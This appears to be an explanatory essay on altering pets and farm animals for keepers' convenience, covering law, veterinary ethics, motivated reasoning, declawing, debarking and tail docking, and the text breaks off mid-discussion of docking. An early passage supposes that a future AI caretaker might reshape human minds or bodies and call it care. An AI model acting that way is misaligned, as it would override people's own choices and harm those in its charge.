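# Altering Domesticated Animals for Their Keepers' Convenience, and Whether an AI Caretaker Might Do the Same to People

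## Who decides, who benefits, and how to tell care from convenience

People have long changed the animals they live with. Breeding has given some dogs flat faces and others a placid temper. Veterinarians declaw cats, cut the vocal folds of dogs that bark too much, and spay or neuter both. Pig farmers cut off piglets' tails. An alteration is any lasting change to an animal's body or temperament made by surgery, drugs, breeding or gene editing. An animal's keeper is the person or institution that controls its food, movement, medical treatment and breeding. The keeper usually decides whether to alter the animal, and often says the alteration is for the animal's own good.

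Sometimes an alteration is for the animal's good, as its keeper says. But keepers often benefit too, from a quieter house, an undamaged sofa or a barn that is cheaper to run, and the animal cannot agree or refuse. This makes it hard for both outsiders and keepers to tell care from convenience.

Some writers think advanced AI systems could one day look after humanity roughly as people look after pets. Such a caretaker might find it easier to reshape human minds or bodies than to meet the needs people have now, and might call that care.

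### The owner, the patient and the person who pays

Almost all legal systems treat animals as property, according to Practice Source's *Legal categories for animals still divide — and limit — animal rights*. People can buy, own, sell and use animals, while people themselves have legal personality and can go to court to assert their rights. *Animal Welfare Considerations and Ethical Dilemmas Inherent in the Euthanasia* of blind dogs describes companion animals as tangible personal property and says owners may have them killed for any reason. A veterinarian asked to put down a blind dog must still decide whether the killing is justified.

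Some countries have moved away from treating animals as things. In Spain, creditors could once seize an animal to settle its owner's debts, and separating couples could divide it with their other property. A-LAW's *From Property to Sentient Beings* credits a 2021 law with ending this by recognizing animals as living beings "endowed with sensitivity" and giving them a status distinct from inanimate property. How far this goes is less clear. In *Spain Poised to Recognize Animal Sentience Within Civil Code*, written before the reform passed, the Animal Legal Defense Fund expected animals to remain property under it, in a kind of third category. Under Slovakia's 2018 change to its civil code, the rules on movable things still apply to animals unless they contradict an animal's nature as a living creature, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Brussels Recognizes Animals as Sentient Beings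 Distinct from Objects*. *Neither Persons nor Things*, a survey of such reforms in European private law, finds that none gives animals a legal personality like that of humans or corporations.

*Ethical Challenges Posed by Advanced Veterinary Care in Companion Animal Veterinary Practice* states that all veterinary treatment requires the owner's informed consent. This consent protects the owner's right to decide for the animal, whereas in human medicine it protects the patient. A fully informed owner can still choose something that is bad for the animal.

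The veterinarian therefore has duties to both the animal and the client. In the United Kingdom, the profession's regulator, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), sets these out in its *Code of Professional Conduct for Veterinary Surgeons*. Veterinarians must make animal health and welfare their first consideration. They must also respect clients' needs and requirements, obtain informed consent, and tell a client about any conflict of interest. When these duties conflict, veterinarians should balance them, "having regard first to animal welfare."

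The American wording protects the animal less firmly. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) revised its ethical principles in June 2024. *House passes updated ethics document, new transport policy* (Nolen, 2024) reports that members should now act in their patients' best interests "in balance with" those of clients, the environment and the public. The revised text also lets a veterinarian turn away a client who asks for something unethical. But "in balance with" does not specify whose interests should prevail when an owner wants an operation that the animal does not need.

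Bernard Rollin, an American philosopher who worked on veterinary ethics for decades, thought veterinarians should behave like pediatricians rather than garage mechanics. A mechanic's duty is to the car's owner, who is free to scrap the car rather than fix it. A pediatrician owes a duty to the child, even though the parents give consent and pay the bill. But veterinarians have a financial incentive to act like mechanics, since a dissatisfied client can take the animal and the fee to another practice.

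### Treatment, convenience and the many cases that are both

A therapeutic procedure, such as removing a tumor, treats or prevents a specific illness in the individual who undergoes it. A convenience alteration mainly makes the animal easier or more pleasant to keep.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advised on the subject before the EU adopted its 2026 regulation on dogs and cats, draws the line in a similar place. Its *Scientific and technical assistance on welfare aspects related to housing and health* uses the term "convenience surgery" for operations on pets that have no veterinary justification, such as declawing, debarking, tail docking and ear cropping. The term depends on the reason for the operation, so a surgeon who removes part of a dog's tail to treat a medical condition is not performing convenience surgery.

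British law works in much the same way. RCVS's *Miscellaneous procedures* warns veterinarians that clients may ask for procedures for their "sole convenience." It explains that the law allows mutilations, meaning procedures that interfere with sensitive tissue or bone, only for medical treatment or where specific regulations permit them. The World Small Animal Veterinary Association goes a little further and opposes physical alteration for looks or to control behavior, according to the veterinary news site MRCVSonline.

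Few procedures benefit only the owner, so few count as done for "sole" convenience. Bain (2020) points out in *Surgical and Behavioral Relationships With Welfare* that veterinary surgery ranges from treating an existing problem to preventing a future one. Some operations, such as castration, also affect how the animal behaves.

Spaying a female dog can serve both the owner's convenience and the dog's health. An unspayed bitch comes into heat every six or seven months on average. For about nine days she has a bloody discharge and attracts males but refuses them, and for another five to fifteen days she seeks males out and accepts them. Most owners find this a nuisance, and many worry about puppies. Spaying removes both problems and also protects the dog against pyometra, an infection of the uterus that can kill. EFSA cites a finding that around 24% of unspayed bitches develop pyometra by the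 age of ten. That risk is a serious medical reason to spay, even though roughly three in four of the dogs would have escaped the infection.

Spaying, then, is both preventive medicine and a household convenience. An owner who mentions only the medical benefit may be right about it and still not be giving her main reason for the surgery. Imagining each benefit gone in turn can help identify that reason. An owner who would still book the surgery if bitches never got pyometra, but not if heats were clean, quiet and infertile, is choosing it for convenience, however much it also helps the dog.

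The medical reason does not automatically apply to similar animals either. *Companion animal ethics* (Sandøe, Corr and Palmer, 2013) argues that routinely neutering dogs with little chance to breed, particularly confined males, is not justified by the dogs' own welfare, because a higher risk of very serious diseases may well outweigh the benefits. According to *The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering*, veterinary bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom strongly encourage neutering, while Germany, Norway and Sweden require a medical reason. Dogs' bodies are unlikely to differ enough between these countries to explain the disagreement, so it probably comes from differences in what people count as a good reason.

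### What an alteration can take from an animal

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The most common standard is welfare, which has three parts: health, feelings and natural behavior. An animal is healthy if it is free of disease and injury and its body works. Its feelings include pain, fear, hunger and pleasure. It can behave naturally if it can do the things its kind is strongly inclined to do.

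These components often conflict. Sandøe and colleagues give the example of an overweight dog. A strict diet may lengthen its life, but the dog will spend more of that life hungry. They also describe a growing view that cats fare best indoors, which puts safety ahead of the freer, riskier life most cats used to have. For farm animals, people tend to argue the opposite, that they should have more room to roam. So when a keeper says a change "improves welfare", it may improve one component and worsen another.

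Bodily integrity is the interest in keeping one's body whole, apart from any pain or illness that losing a part might cause. Suppose a surgeon removes a puppy's tail under perfect anesthesia, and the dog heals completely and never misses it. If only health and feelings count, it is hard to say what went wrong. Someone who values bodily integrity would say that the dog lost part of its body for no reason that serves the dog. Philosophers disagree about whether an animal can have this interest if it has no idea of its body as its own.

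Rollin borrowed the word "telos" from Aristotle and used it to mean the needs and activities that make up a kind of animal's nature. Scratching is part of a cat's telos, and rooting in soil is part of a pig's. Telos gives us a standard for judging which natural behaviors matter most. By that standard, a cat loses more if it can't scratch than if it can't sleep on the kitchen counter. Surgery can stop an animal from acting on its telos. Breeding and gene editing raise a further problem because they may change the telos itself.

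Not everyone accepts these standards. On a contractarian view, which grounds moral duties in agreements among people, only human welfare counts directly, so an owner who wants a dog neutered needs no further justification. For a strict contractarian, the distinction between care and convenience matters little morally. A utilitarian, who weighs pleasures and pains, has to consider that neutering deprives dogs of mating and raising young but also spares them sexual frustration. The distinction between care and convenience does matter to owners who say they act for their animals' sake, and their reasons are the ones that need checking.

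### Why the person who gains is a poor judge

Rationalization means justifying a decision with a reason that did not drive it and would not hold up if the alternatives were fairly considered. It need not involve lying, since most keepers who give a poor reason probably believe it. Psychologists have a reasonable explanation for how that happens.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews several decades of experiments on how wishes affect beliefs. Kunda distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one, which she calls a directional goal. She found that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias enters as they search for material for that case. They recall facts and apply rules of evidence that support the conclusion,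 and do not notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. This produces what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two colleagues, calls an "illusion of objectivity."

One of her own experiments shows the pattern. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine, and so had something serious to lose if the article was true, found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as minor.

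A second experiment gave participants the motive more directly. They watched someone get a perfect score on a history quiz, and expected to play a trivia game either with that person or against them. Those who expected to play against the person rated their ability lower than those who expected to play with them. They could not deny the perfect score, but they judged that the average student would do better on the quiz and that luck played a bigger part in it.

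A cat owner who wants to stop her cat scratching the furniture is in a similar position. She cannot deny that declawing is surgery, but she can remember a friend's cat that seemed fine afterwards and forget another that did not, or decide that indoor cats hardly use their claws. The veterinarian who earns a fee from the operation also has a directional goal. Both can reach the convenient conclusion without being dishonest, and the cat cannot tell them what they have left out.

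Good intentions are weak protection against bias. In research that Kunda reviews, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read studies on whether it deters crime, and each side was harsher about the methods of the study it disliked. Telling people to be objective and unbiased had no effect, but asking them how they would have judged the same study had it reached the opposite result removed the bias. In other experiments, people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgment to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Participants in those experiments had no stake in the answer. Kunda suspected that for people who do have a stake, a stronger wish to be accurate might even produce more elaborate excuses, although nobody had properly tested this when she wrote.

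Kunda describes the evidence for a biased memory search as mostly indirect and "by no means ironclad," and many of the studies could also reflect what participants already believed. The experiments concerned matters like coffee and quizzes, so applying them to keepers of animals is an inference, though a fairly modest one. A motive also does not make a conclusion false. The owner who would love to be rid of heats is still right that spaying protects against pyometra. But her motive makes her confidence poor evidence, so the justification has to rest on facts that someone without her interest could check.

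### Five questions to ask of any alteration

The following questions ask for such facts. None of them settles a case alone, and a convenience alteration may turn out to be defensible.

1. Who gains? Keepers, veterinarians, breeders and the animal may all benefit, in different amounts. It is useful to ask whether the keeper would still want the change if the animal's benefit were the only one.

2. Was accommodation possible? Accommodation means changing the surroundings or the keeper's habits instead of changing the animal, for example by giving a cat something else to scratch. Keepers often reply with the surrender argument, the claim that without the alteration the animal would be given up, abandoned or killed. This can be true. EFSA notes that some owners do get rid of cats over unwanted scratching. But the keeper who makes the argument is usually also the person who would do the surrendering,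 so the claim needs evidence about what owners actually do when the alteration is unavailable.

3. Can the change be undone? A keeper can stop a drug if it turns out badly, though not every effect will fade. No one can give back an amputated toe bone. A trait that breeders have fixed across a whole breed may take many generations to reverse, if other dogs still carry the genes to do it.

4. Who checks the decision? A veterinarian who depends on the client's fee is a weaker check than a law or an independent reviewer. Timing matters as well. A keeper who knows in advance that she will have to defend her choice has a reason to look at the evidence differently, while a review after the surgery can only find fault.

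5. What evidence did anyone gather from the animals afterwards? Surveys of satisfied owners mainly measure the keeper's gain. Better evidence comes from examining altered animals for pain, illness and changed behavior, comparing them with similar animals that kept their bodies intact, and following both groups for long enough that slow harms have time to appear.

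## Declawing cats and debarking dogs

Scratching keeps a cat's claws in condition, marks its territory visually and with scent, and stretches its front legs, but it also damages sofas. In a survey that Bain reviews, 52% of owners said their cat scratched in the wrong places. Among owners of declawed cats, 45% had chosen the surgery to prevent damage and 27% to prevent injuries to people or other pets.

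Between 20% and 24% of cats in the United States are declawed, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill to ban the surgery. More than 30 countries have banned declawing, according to CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site.

### What the surgeon removes

Declawing a cat, or onychectomy, removes the last bone of the toe along with the claw, because the claw grows from tissue wrapped around that bone and would grow back if removed alone. With the cat under general anesthesia, the surgeon cuts through the joint between the last two bones of the toe, severs the tendon that bends the tip, lifts out the last bone with its claw, and closes the wound. The surgeon does this to all ten front toes and sometimes to the back toes too.

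Surgeons declaw cats with a scalpel, a laser or, more crudely, guillotine nail clippers, which cut through the last toe bone and leave its base in the toe. With all three methods, the cat afterwards puts its weight on the ends of its middle toe bones, which used to sit inside a joint. Campaigners often compare the operation to cutting off a person's fingers at the last knuckle. The comparison is anatomically fair, but it leaves out the effect on walking, because cats bear their weight on their toes.

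In a tendonectomy, the surgeon leaves the claws and bones in place but cuts the tendon that the cat uses to extend each claw, so the claws stay sheathed. They keep growing, and the cat can no longer wear them down properly, so someone has to clip them. An owner who can do this could probably have clipped the claws without the surgery.

Neither operation removes the urge to scratch. EFSA reports that declawed cats still go through the motions of scratching, even those declawed shortly after birth.

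### What happens to the cats

Declawing hurts, and veterinarians disagree about how well drugs control the pain. According to EFSA's review, painkillers can manage it, though some cats were lame for up to four to six months. By contrast, the American Association of Feline Practitioners' *Literature Review and Summaries* (2024) covers 20 studies of pain relief after declawing and concludes that none found a drug that met the cats' needs. Cats still needed pain relief 12 days after surgery, the latest point studied, but most went home with a few days' supply of painkillers or none.

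*Pain and adverse behavior in declawed cats* (Martell-Moran, Solano and Townsend, 2017), the best-known study of later effects, compared 137 declawed cats with 137 cats of the same ages that still had their claws. In each group, 88 were pets visiting a clinic and 49 lived in a shelter. Martell-Moran pressed along each cat's spine to test for back pain, and counted a cat as being in pain only if it reacted and showed other signs of pain. She searched two years of records for biting during handling, unprovoked attacks and soiling outside the litter box. She also looked for overgrooming, where a cat licks or chews its fur away. Solano, a radiologist, examined X-rays of the declawed paws without knowing the cats' histories.

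Martell-Moran and colleagues found leftover pieces of the last toe bone in 86 of the 137 declawed cats (63%). The table gives the number of cats with each problem, calculated from their published counts.

| Problem | Intact (137 cats) | Declawed, no bone left (51 cats) | Declawed, bone left (86 cats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | 17 (12%) | 9 (18%) | 30 (35%) |
| Soiling | 12 (9%) | 14 (27%) | 42 (49%) |
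| Biting | 9 (7%) | 9 (18%) | 24 (28%) |
| Unprovoked attacks | 5 (4%) | 1 (2%) | 13 (15%) |
| Overgrooming | 5 (4%) | 3 (6%) | 11 (13%) |

Of all the declawed cats, 41% soiled, compared with 9% of the cats with claws, so declawed cats were between four and five times as likely to soil. The odds ratio was higher, at 7.2, because odds are the number of cats with a problem divided by the number without it. The odds ratio was 4.5 for biting and 2.9 for back pain.

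Good surgery helped. Declawed cats with no bone left behind did not have clearly more back pain than intact cats, but they still bit and soiled outside the litter box more often. Martell-Moran and colleagues suggest that digging in gravelly litter hurts a sore paw, so the cat looks for something soft, like a carpet. They also point out that a frightened cat without claws has only its teeth to defend itself with.

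The study has several weaknesses. Martell-Moran knew which cats were declawed when she examined them, and the Paw Project's *Martell-Moran article about the detrimental effects of declawing* describes her as a director of that group, which campaigns against the surgery. The sample consisted of whichever cats came to two sites, including cats with urinary disease. A single episode of soiling counted as a problem, and the records did not always show whether a problem began before or after the surgery.

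That last weakness matters because owners may choose declawing for cats that are already difficult. Martell-Moran and colleagues reply that nobody declaws a cat for back pain, and that no published study gives unprovoked attacks as a reason for the surgery. Their reply is more convincing for back pain than for biting, since many owners declaw to prevent injuries, and a cat that scratches people may also bite them. The comparison between declawed cats with and without leftover bone fragments is more persuasive. Cats with fragments had more back pain and more soiling, and an owner's reasons for booking the surgery can hardly affect how much bone the surgeon leaves in the toe. The difference in unprovoked attacks is much less reliable, because only one cat in the group without fragments attacked anyone.

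Only one of the 137 declawed cats came in because its owner thought it was in pain. Four cats had visibly regrown claws, and none of their owners knew. Owner surveys tend to favor the surgery, but they are hard to rely on because owners can see that their furniture is intact much more easily than they can tell that a cat's back is sore. *The Effects of Onychectomy (Declawing) on Antebrachial Myology*, a study of declawed wild cats, notes that owners generally say declawing met or exceeded their expectations and improved their relationship with the cat.

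A team at the Université de Montréal has since tried to measure the harm more directly. Éric Troncy, one of the researchers, describes their 2025 study in *It is time for a global ban of declaw in cats*. The team compared 24 healthy cats, 125 cats with osteoarthritis that still had all their claws, and 39 declawed cats with osteoarthritis. They tested how the cats responded to touch, how well their nerves carried signals, and how they spread their weight when walking. The declawed cats had more nerve damage, greater sensitivity to pain and worse mobility, especially if they were heavy. Vet Candy's *Beyond the Procedure*, a trade summary of the study, adds that cats declawed on two paws did about as badly as cats declawed on four.

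These measurements have the big advantage of not depending on what owners notice. But the study had no group of declawed cats with healthy joints, so it shows how declawed cats fare when they also have arthritis and provides little evidence about those without it. For a fair comparison, the groups also have to match closely in age and severity of arthritis. The same laboratory's later paper, *Alterations in sensory and motor nerve conduction associated with age and osteoarthritis* (Castel, Delsart and colleagues, 2026), links changes in nerve conduction to age and arthritis themselves. Troncy writes that declawing sets cats on "a lifelong path of pain." That may be true of many cats, but a study of 39 arthritic cats is not enough to establish it for declawed cats in general.

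The AVMA's delegates argued over the same point in July 2025. The draft of their new policy said that declawing "often" results in chronic pain. AVMA News' *Discussion precedes HOD actions on cat declawing, animal pain, other resolutions* (2025) reports that some delegates wanted hard numbers to support "often," and the delegates changed it to "may." On the evidence so far, "may" is too weak for soiling and biting but about right for chronic pain, because nobody has a good estimate of how many cats it affects.

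### Would owners give up their cats?

Defenders of declawing often argue that it keeps owners from giving up their cats, and this argument has some support. AVMA's *Literature review on the welfare implications of Declawing of Domestic Cats* (2019) cites a survey in which respondents estimated that about half of their clients would no longer own their cat if it had kept its claws. It also reports that daily scratching raises the risk that an owner will take a cat to a shelter, and that declawing lowers that risk.

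Estimates like the first are weak evidence. The client paid for the surgery, the clinic took the money, and neither had to find out what would have happened without the surgery. Shelter counts are better but ambiguous. Bain describes a shelter where 9% of the cats were declawed, at a time when an estimated 24% of all cats were, though Bain calls that rough 24% figure anecdotal. Declawing may keep cats in their homes, or people who will pay for surgery may be more committed to their cats to begin with.

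A ban provides a better test because it applies to committed and uncommitted owners alike. British Columbia banned elective declawing in 2018, and Ellis and colleagues (2022) compared cats entering the province's shelters before and after the ban. If many owners would give up a cat they could not declaw, more cats should have arrived after the ban. But *Controversial Topics in Animal Welfare in Latin America*, a review that covers this research, reports that the ban increased neither surrenders nor euthanasia, and that few owners gave up cats for scratching in the first place.

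Such a comparison has limits. Something else, such as a good adoption program, could have lowered the numbers while the ban raised them. Shelters also have no record of cats that owners gave to relatives or left by a road. And if most veterinarians in the province had already stopped declawing, the ban would have changed little. The California Assembly's analysis cites figures suggesting that surrenders fell in cities that banned declawing, but these came from the legislator who wrote an earlier bill to ban it.

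Even so, if the surrender argument were right, surrenders would have risen, and no rise has appeared. Declawing may also cause some surrenders by leading to soiling and biting, which are common reasons for giving up a cat. Some owners surely do mean it when they say that the claws or the cat must go, but a veterinarian can't easily tell them apart from owners who would have bought a scratching post.

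### Scratching posts, trimming and owners who cannot risk a scratch

Most owners have cheaper options than surgery. A tall, sturdy scratching post gives the cat somewhere to stretch and leave its marks, and works best next to furniture the cat already scratches. Regular trimming blunts the claws. Soft plastic caps glued over the claws do the same for a few weeks, until the caps fall off with the old layer of claw. All of these take some time and patience, and none works perfectly.

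Some states allow landlords to require that any cat on the property be declawed, according to the *Antebrachial Myology* study. A tenant who loves her cat may then have to either have part of each clawed toe amputated or give up her apartment. The surgery protects the property of a landlord who may never meet the cat.

The best case for declawing concerns owners for whom a scratch is dangerous. These include people with weakened immune systems, who are more vulnerable to infections that cats carry, and people who have bleeding disorders or take blood thinners. The surgery is still not therapeutic for the cat, but protecting the owner's health is a much more serious reason than protecting her furniture. The AVMA once accepted this reason outright. Its 2003 position statement allowed declawing when a cat's clawing posed a risk of disease to its owner, or when attempts to stop destructive clawing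 had failed (AVMA, 2003).

It is less clear whether the surgery protects these owners. Martell-Moran and colleagues note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends flea control, keeping cats indoors and avoiding rough play, but not declawing. They also cite an emergency room study of cat wounds in which 20% of the puncture wounds from bites became infected, but none of the scratches did. If declawing makes a cat more likely to bite, it may replace a smaller risk of infection with a larger one, and people on blood thinners will bleed from bites as well as scratches.

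This does not settle every case, since a frail person who lives alone may be unable to hold a cat still for a trim, and an old cat may be hard to rehome. But the safety argument for declawing depends on evidence that it reduces serious injuries overall, and the evidence on bites suggests that it might not. The argument also applies to only a small part of the declawing veterinarians have done, since nearly half of the owners in Bain's figures wanted to prevent damage.

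### How California banned declawing

West Hollywood passed the first declawing ban in the United States in 2003. The California Veterinary Medical Association (CVMA) sued the city, then sponsored a state law in 2008 to stop local governments from restricting what licensed professionals may do. Eight Californian cities had bans by the time that law stopped others from passing them.

Campaigners then turned to the state legislature, where five bills failed between 2018 and 2024. CalMatters attributes the failures to the CVMA's resistance, and reports that the association spent at least $1 million on lobbying during those years. Most of the bills died when a committee or chamber declined to take them up, and legislators rarely voted one down in public.

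Assemblymember Alex Lee introduced the sixth attempt, AB 867, in 2025. The CVMA's lobbyist, Christina DiCaro, told a committee that many members had not declawed a cat in years, and that when they had, it was because the owner was on blood thinners. But the association's main objection was that legislators should not tell veterinarians which procedures they may perform. In its written opposition, the association warned of "a dangerous precedent" and complained that the bill singled out veterinarians among health professionals. DiCaro also objected to a clause that would have made veterinarians report medically necessary declawings to the licensing board. She feared that activists would obtain the names through public records requests and target the people on the list.

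The last worry was reasonable, and the final law contains no such clause. The argument from professional judgment is harder to accept, because AB 867 still lets veterinarians declaw a cat for medical reasons. Veterinarians do need room to decide what an individual patient needs, and a legislature is badly placed to write treatment plans. But the law only bars them from amputating healthy toes because an owner wants it, and veterinary training gives them no special authority to decide whether protecting furniture justifies that. Lee told CalMatters that the lobby had stopped defending the procedure on its merits.

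The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 867* (2025) allows only veterinarians to declaw a cat or cut its claw tendons, and only for a "therapeutic purpose," meaning a medically necessary procedure for an infection, disease, injury or abnormal condition in the claw, nail bed or toe bone that endangers the cat's health. The definition excludes cosmetic procedures and any done "to make the feline more convenient to keep or handle." Trimming claws and using claw caps remain legal. A veterinarian who breaks the rule can be fined or lose their license. The Assembly passed the bill 72 to 0 in April, the Senate passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it on October 9, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

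The law makes no exception for an owner's health. *California's Bill To Ban Cat Declawing Will Take Effect in 2026*, from the office of Assemblymember Alex Lee, says that experts recommend hygiene and parasite control instead of declawing for owners with weak immune systems. The AVMA has revised its own policy and now "strongly discourages" declawing but opposes bans. Its delegates refused to say that the surgery must be "medically" necessary, partly because this might restrict veterinarians when an owner is immunocompromised.

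Published counts of the states that ban cat declawing differ. dvm360's *California joins growing list of states banning cat declawing* (2025) lists California and six others: Illinois, New York, Maryland, Virginia, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. HumanePro, a publication of the campaign group Humane World for Animals, counts five, leaving out Illinois and Virginia. dvm360 appears to be wrong about Illinois, since HumanePro describes the Illinois ban as a bill that supporters were still trying to pass in 2026.

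Virginia passed a law in 2024 that rules out declawing for "reasons of convenience," according to 13News Now's *Declawing cats will be illegal in Virginia starting July 1*. But the Paw Project's *Flawed Virginia Bill Signed by Governor* (2024) objects that a veterinarian may still declaw any cat if a physician writes that its scratches could endanger someone. At the end of 2025, six states had declawing laws: New York (2019), Maryland (2022), Virginia (2024), and Massachusetts, Rhode Island and California (all 2025). The count is five if Virginia's exception is considered too wide for its law to be a ban. Washington, D.C., and several cities elsewhere also have bans.

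### Debarking

A dog's bark comes from its vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx that vibrate as air passes between them. Debarking, also called devocalization, removes part or all of these folds. The dog can still bark afterwards, but the sound is usually hoarse or muffled and doesn't carry as far.

Surgeons reach the folds through the mouth or the neck. The mouth route is quicker. The surgeon holds the anesthetized dog's jaws open and removes a piece of each fold with long forceps or a punch. This leaves no external wound, but it is hard to remove the folds completely, and scar tissue can fill the gap and vibrate in their place. Much of the bark may then return within months, and some owners go back for a second operation. In the neck route, the surgeon cuts through the skin and the cartilage of the larynx, removes more of each fold under direct view, and stitches the larynx closed.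 The result usually lasts longer, but the operation is bigger.

Scarring is the main danger of both debarking methods. If the raw edges of the vocal cords heal toward each other, they can form a web across the airway. A dog with a narrowed airway may struggle to breathe when it runs or gets hot, and fixing this takes more surgery on the same scarred tissue. Dogs may also cough, gag or inhale food and water.

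How often any of this happens is uncertain. Published evidence on debarked dogs is thin, less substantial than the research on declawed cats, and relies heavily on clinical experience and owners' reports. Owners who say their debarked dogs seem perfectly happy may be right, but owners of declawed cats said much the same about cats with back pain.

The AVMA has treated debarking as a last resort, for a qualified veterinarian to perform only after attempts to change the dog's behavior have failed. A 2010 Massachusetts law goes further. It prohibits devocalizing a dog or cat unless a licensed veterinarian finds it medically necessary, for example to treat a disease, an injury or a birth defect that causes physical harm. Virginia has since passed a similar ban for dogs, in force from July 1, 2026. The American Kennel Club, which registers pedigree dogs, lobbied against Virginia's ban. It prefers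 the term "bark softening" and called the procedure "non-invasive," although it involves cutting tissue out of the dog's throat.

Defenders of debarking also argue that the surgery keeps owners from surrendering their pets. A barking dog can bring complaints from neighbors, fines and threats of eviction, so its owner may have to silence it or lose it. Noise is harder to contain than scratching, and neighbors can fairly expect to sleep. No debarking ban has been tested as British Columbia's declawing ban has, so it is hard to say how many dogs the surgery saves. The argument also depends on the owner having tried something else first.

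Other remedies depend on why the dog is barking. Dogs bark at strangers, at other dogs, in play, to greet people, to get attention, and when they are alone and frightened. Barks at an intruder tend to be low and harsh, while those of an isolated dog tend to be higher and more drawn out. A dog that barks at passers-by may only need a screen across the window. A bored dog needs exercise and company. A dog that panics when left alone needs gradual practice at being alone, sometimes with medication.

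Debarking treats all of these dogs alike. A dog that barks in greeting can still greet its owner by wagging its tail at the door. The surgery does more damage to a dog that barks because it panics when left alone. Its owner is out when it barks, and may know about the barking only because the neighbors complain. After the surgery the complaints stop and the problem looks solved to the owner, but the dog is still frightened when left alone, and nobody now has a reason to ask why.

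## Docking dogs' tails and cropping their ears

Dogs also communicate with their tails and ears, which breeders have long docked and cropped. Docking removes some or all of the tail. Cropping removes part of the ear flap so that an ear that would hang down stands upright. Before the United Kingdom restricted docking in 2007, breeders regularly or sometimes docked 61 of the 210 breeds that the British Kennel Club recognizes, according to *Investigations regarding tail injuries in working gundogs and terriers in pest control* (Lederer, 2014), a thesis commissioned by the Scottish Government.

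### The two operations

Most docked puppies lose their tails at three to five days old. The person docking them pushes the skin of the tail toward the body, cuts through the tail with scissors or a scalpel, and closes the loose skin over the stump. Some breeders instead use a tight rubber ring, without anesthesia, to cut off the blood supply until the end of the tail dies and drops off (*Cosmetic tail docking*). Veterinary textbooks differ on pain relief. One that Lederer reviews recommends docking before puppies are five days old because older ones would need anesthesia. A later one advises a sedative and local anesthetic even for the youngest puppies, and general anesthesia for those docked at 8 to 12 weeks.

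Newborn puppies' nerves do not yet have a full coating of myelin, the fatty layer that speeds up signals, so people used to assume that the puppies could not feel docking. But nerves with little myelin still carry pain signals, only more slowly. Lederer found only one study of docking pain in puppies, which covered 50 animals. All of them shrieked during the amputation, 24 times on average. They took an average of 138 seconds to fall silent, and one took 14 minutes.

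There is much less evidence about lasting harm. Veterinarians have described neuromas (tangled growths of nerve fibers) in the tail stumps of six dogs. Others have linked very short docks to incontinence and to hernias near the anus. Nobody knows whether removing only the last third of the tail carries the same risks.

Ear cropping comes later, usually at two or three months, when the ears are large enough to shape. The surgeon anesthetizes the puppy, trims each ear flap and stitches the cut edge. The ears then have to stay taped or splinted upright, often for weeks, while the cartilage stiffens, and some still flop over afterward.

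### What dogs do with their tails and ears

Pegram, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write in *Frequency and risk factors for tail injuries in UK dogs* that a tail helps a dog communicate, balance and spread its scent. A confident or threatening dog tends to hold its tail high and stiff, a frightened one tucks it between its legs, and a loose, sweeping wag is usually friendly. Ears tend to point forward when a dog is alert and flatten when it is afraid or submissive.

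A dog can still wag a stump, but other dogs will find it harder to see from a distance. Cropped ears can move, but they stand up even when the dog is relaxed, which may make it look more alert than it is. Other dogs can still go by its posture, face and voice, so the likely result is an occasional misunderstanding with an unfamiliar dog, though it is hard to say how often that happens. A dog that has lost only the last third of its tail probably has less trouble signalling.

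### Old custom, new reasons

The reasons for docking have changed a lot. Lederer lists owners who docked dogs to avoid a tax, prevent rabies, strengthen the back or make the dog faster. Some believed docked parents would have puppies born with short tails, making the operation unnecessary after a generation. Others wanted to keep rats or rival dogs from biting the tail. More recently, breeders have said docking prevents injuries during hunting and keeps feces out of long coats. Bain adds that docking supposedly makes a terrier easier to pull out of a burrow.

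Tail docking outlived many of its justifications. In many breeds it probably continued because the breed standard, the written description that show judges use, came to treat a short tail as the correct look. Lederer's list of traditionally docked breeds offers a rough way to check whether breeders docked mainly to prevent injuries. If they did, the list should include the breeds that injure their tails most.

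Breeders' choice of which dogs to dock only partly matched the risk of tail injury, and custom and looks explain it better than safety does. Breeders docked boxers, English springer spaniels and cocker spaniels, which have the highest odds of tail injury in Pegram and colleagues' study. But they docked none of the 36 hound breeds, although Diesel, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2010), in *Risk factors for tail injuries in dogs in Great Britain*, found a raised risk in greyhounds and whippets. They also docked six of the 23 toy breeds, including the Yorkshire terrier, even though toy breeds have about half the odds of injury of dogs outside the Kennel Club's recognized breeds.

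Ear cropping has a similar history. Owners of fighting and guard dogs cropped their dogs' ears to give opponents less to grip, and later owners liked the alert look. Some also say that upright ears get fewer infections, though cocker spaniels, whose heavy, hanging ears make them prone to infection, aren't cropped. The AVMA opposes cosmetic ear cropping.

### How many dogs to dock to prevent one injury

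Preventing injuries is the best argument for docking, and it can be checked with numbers. A dog with less tail has less to injure, so docking will prevent some injuries. What matters is how many dogs must lose part of their tails for each injury prevented. This number needed to dock is

1 ÷ (risk of injury in undocked dogs − risk of injury in docked dogs).

Diesel and colleagues studied dogs at 52 veterinary practices in Great Britain. About 0.23% had a tail injury in a year, according to the University of Bristol. Docked dogs had far fewer injuries, but because injuries were rare, the team estimated that about 500 dogs would have to be docked to prevent one.

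Lederer's survey of working dogs in Scotland had very different results. Owners reported on 2,860 dogs over the 2010/11 shooting season, and 13.5% of the dogs had hurt their tails at least once. According to *Undocked working dogs at greatest risk of tail injuries in Scotland* (2014), a news summary of the survey, the figure was 56.6% for undocked spaniels and 38.5% for undocked hunt point retrievers, breeds that find, point at and fetch game. Pegram and colleagues report that docking by a third or more cut the likelihood of injury about twentyfold in this survey. For spaniels, that would lower the risk from 56.6% to about 2.8%, a difference of 53.8 percentage points, so a breeder would need to dock about two spaniels to prevent one injury (1 ÷ 0.538 ≈ 1.9).

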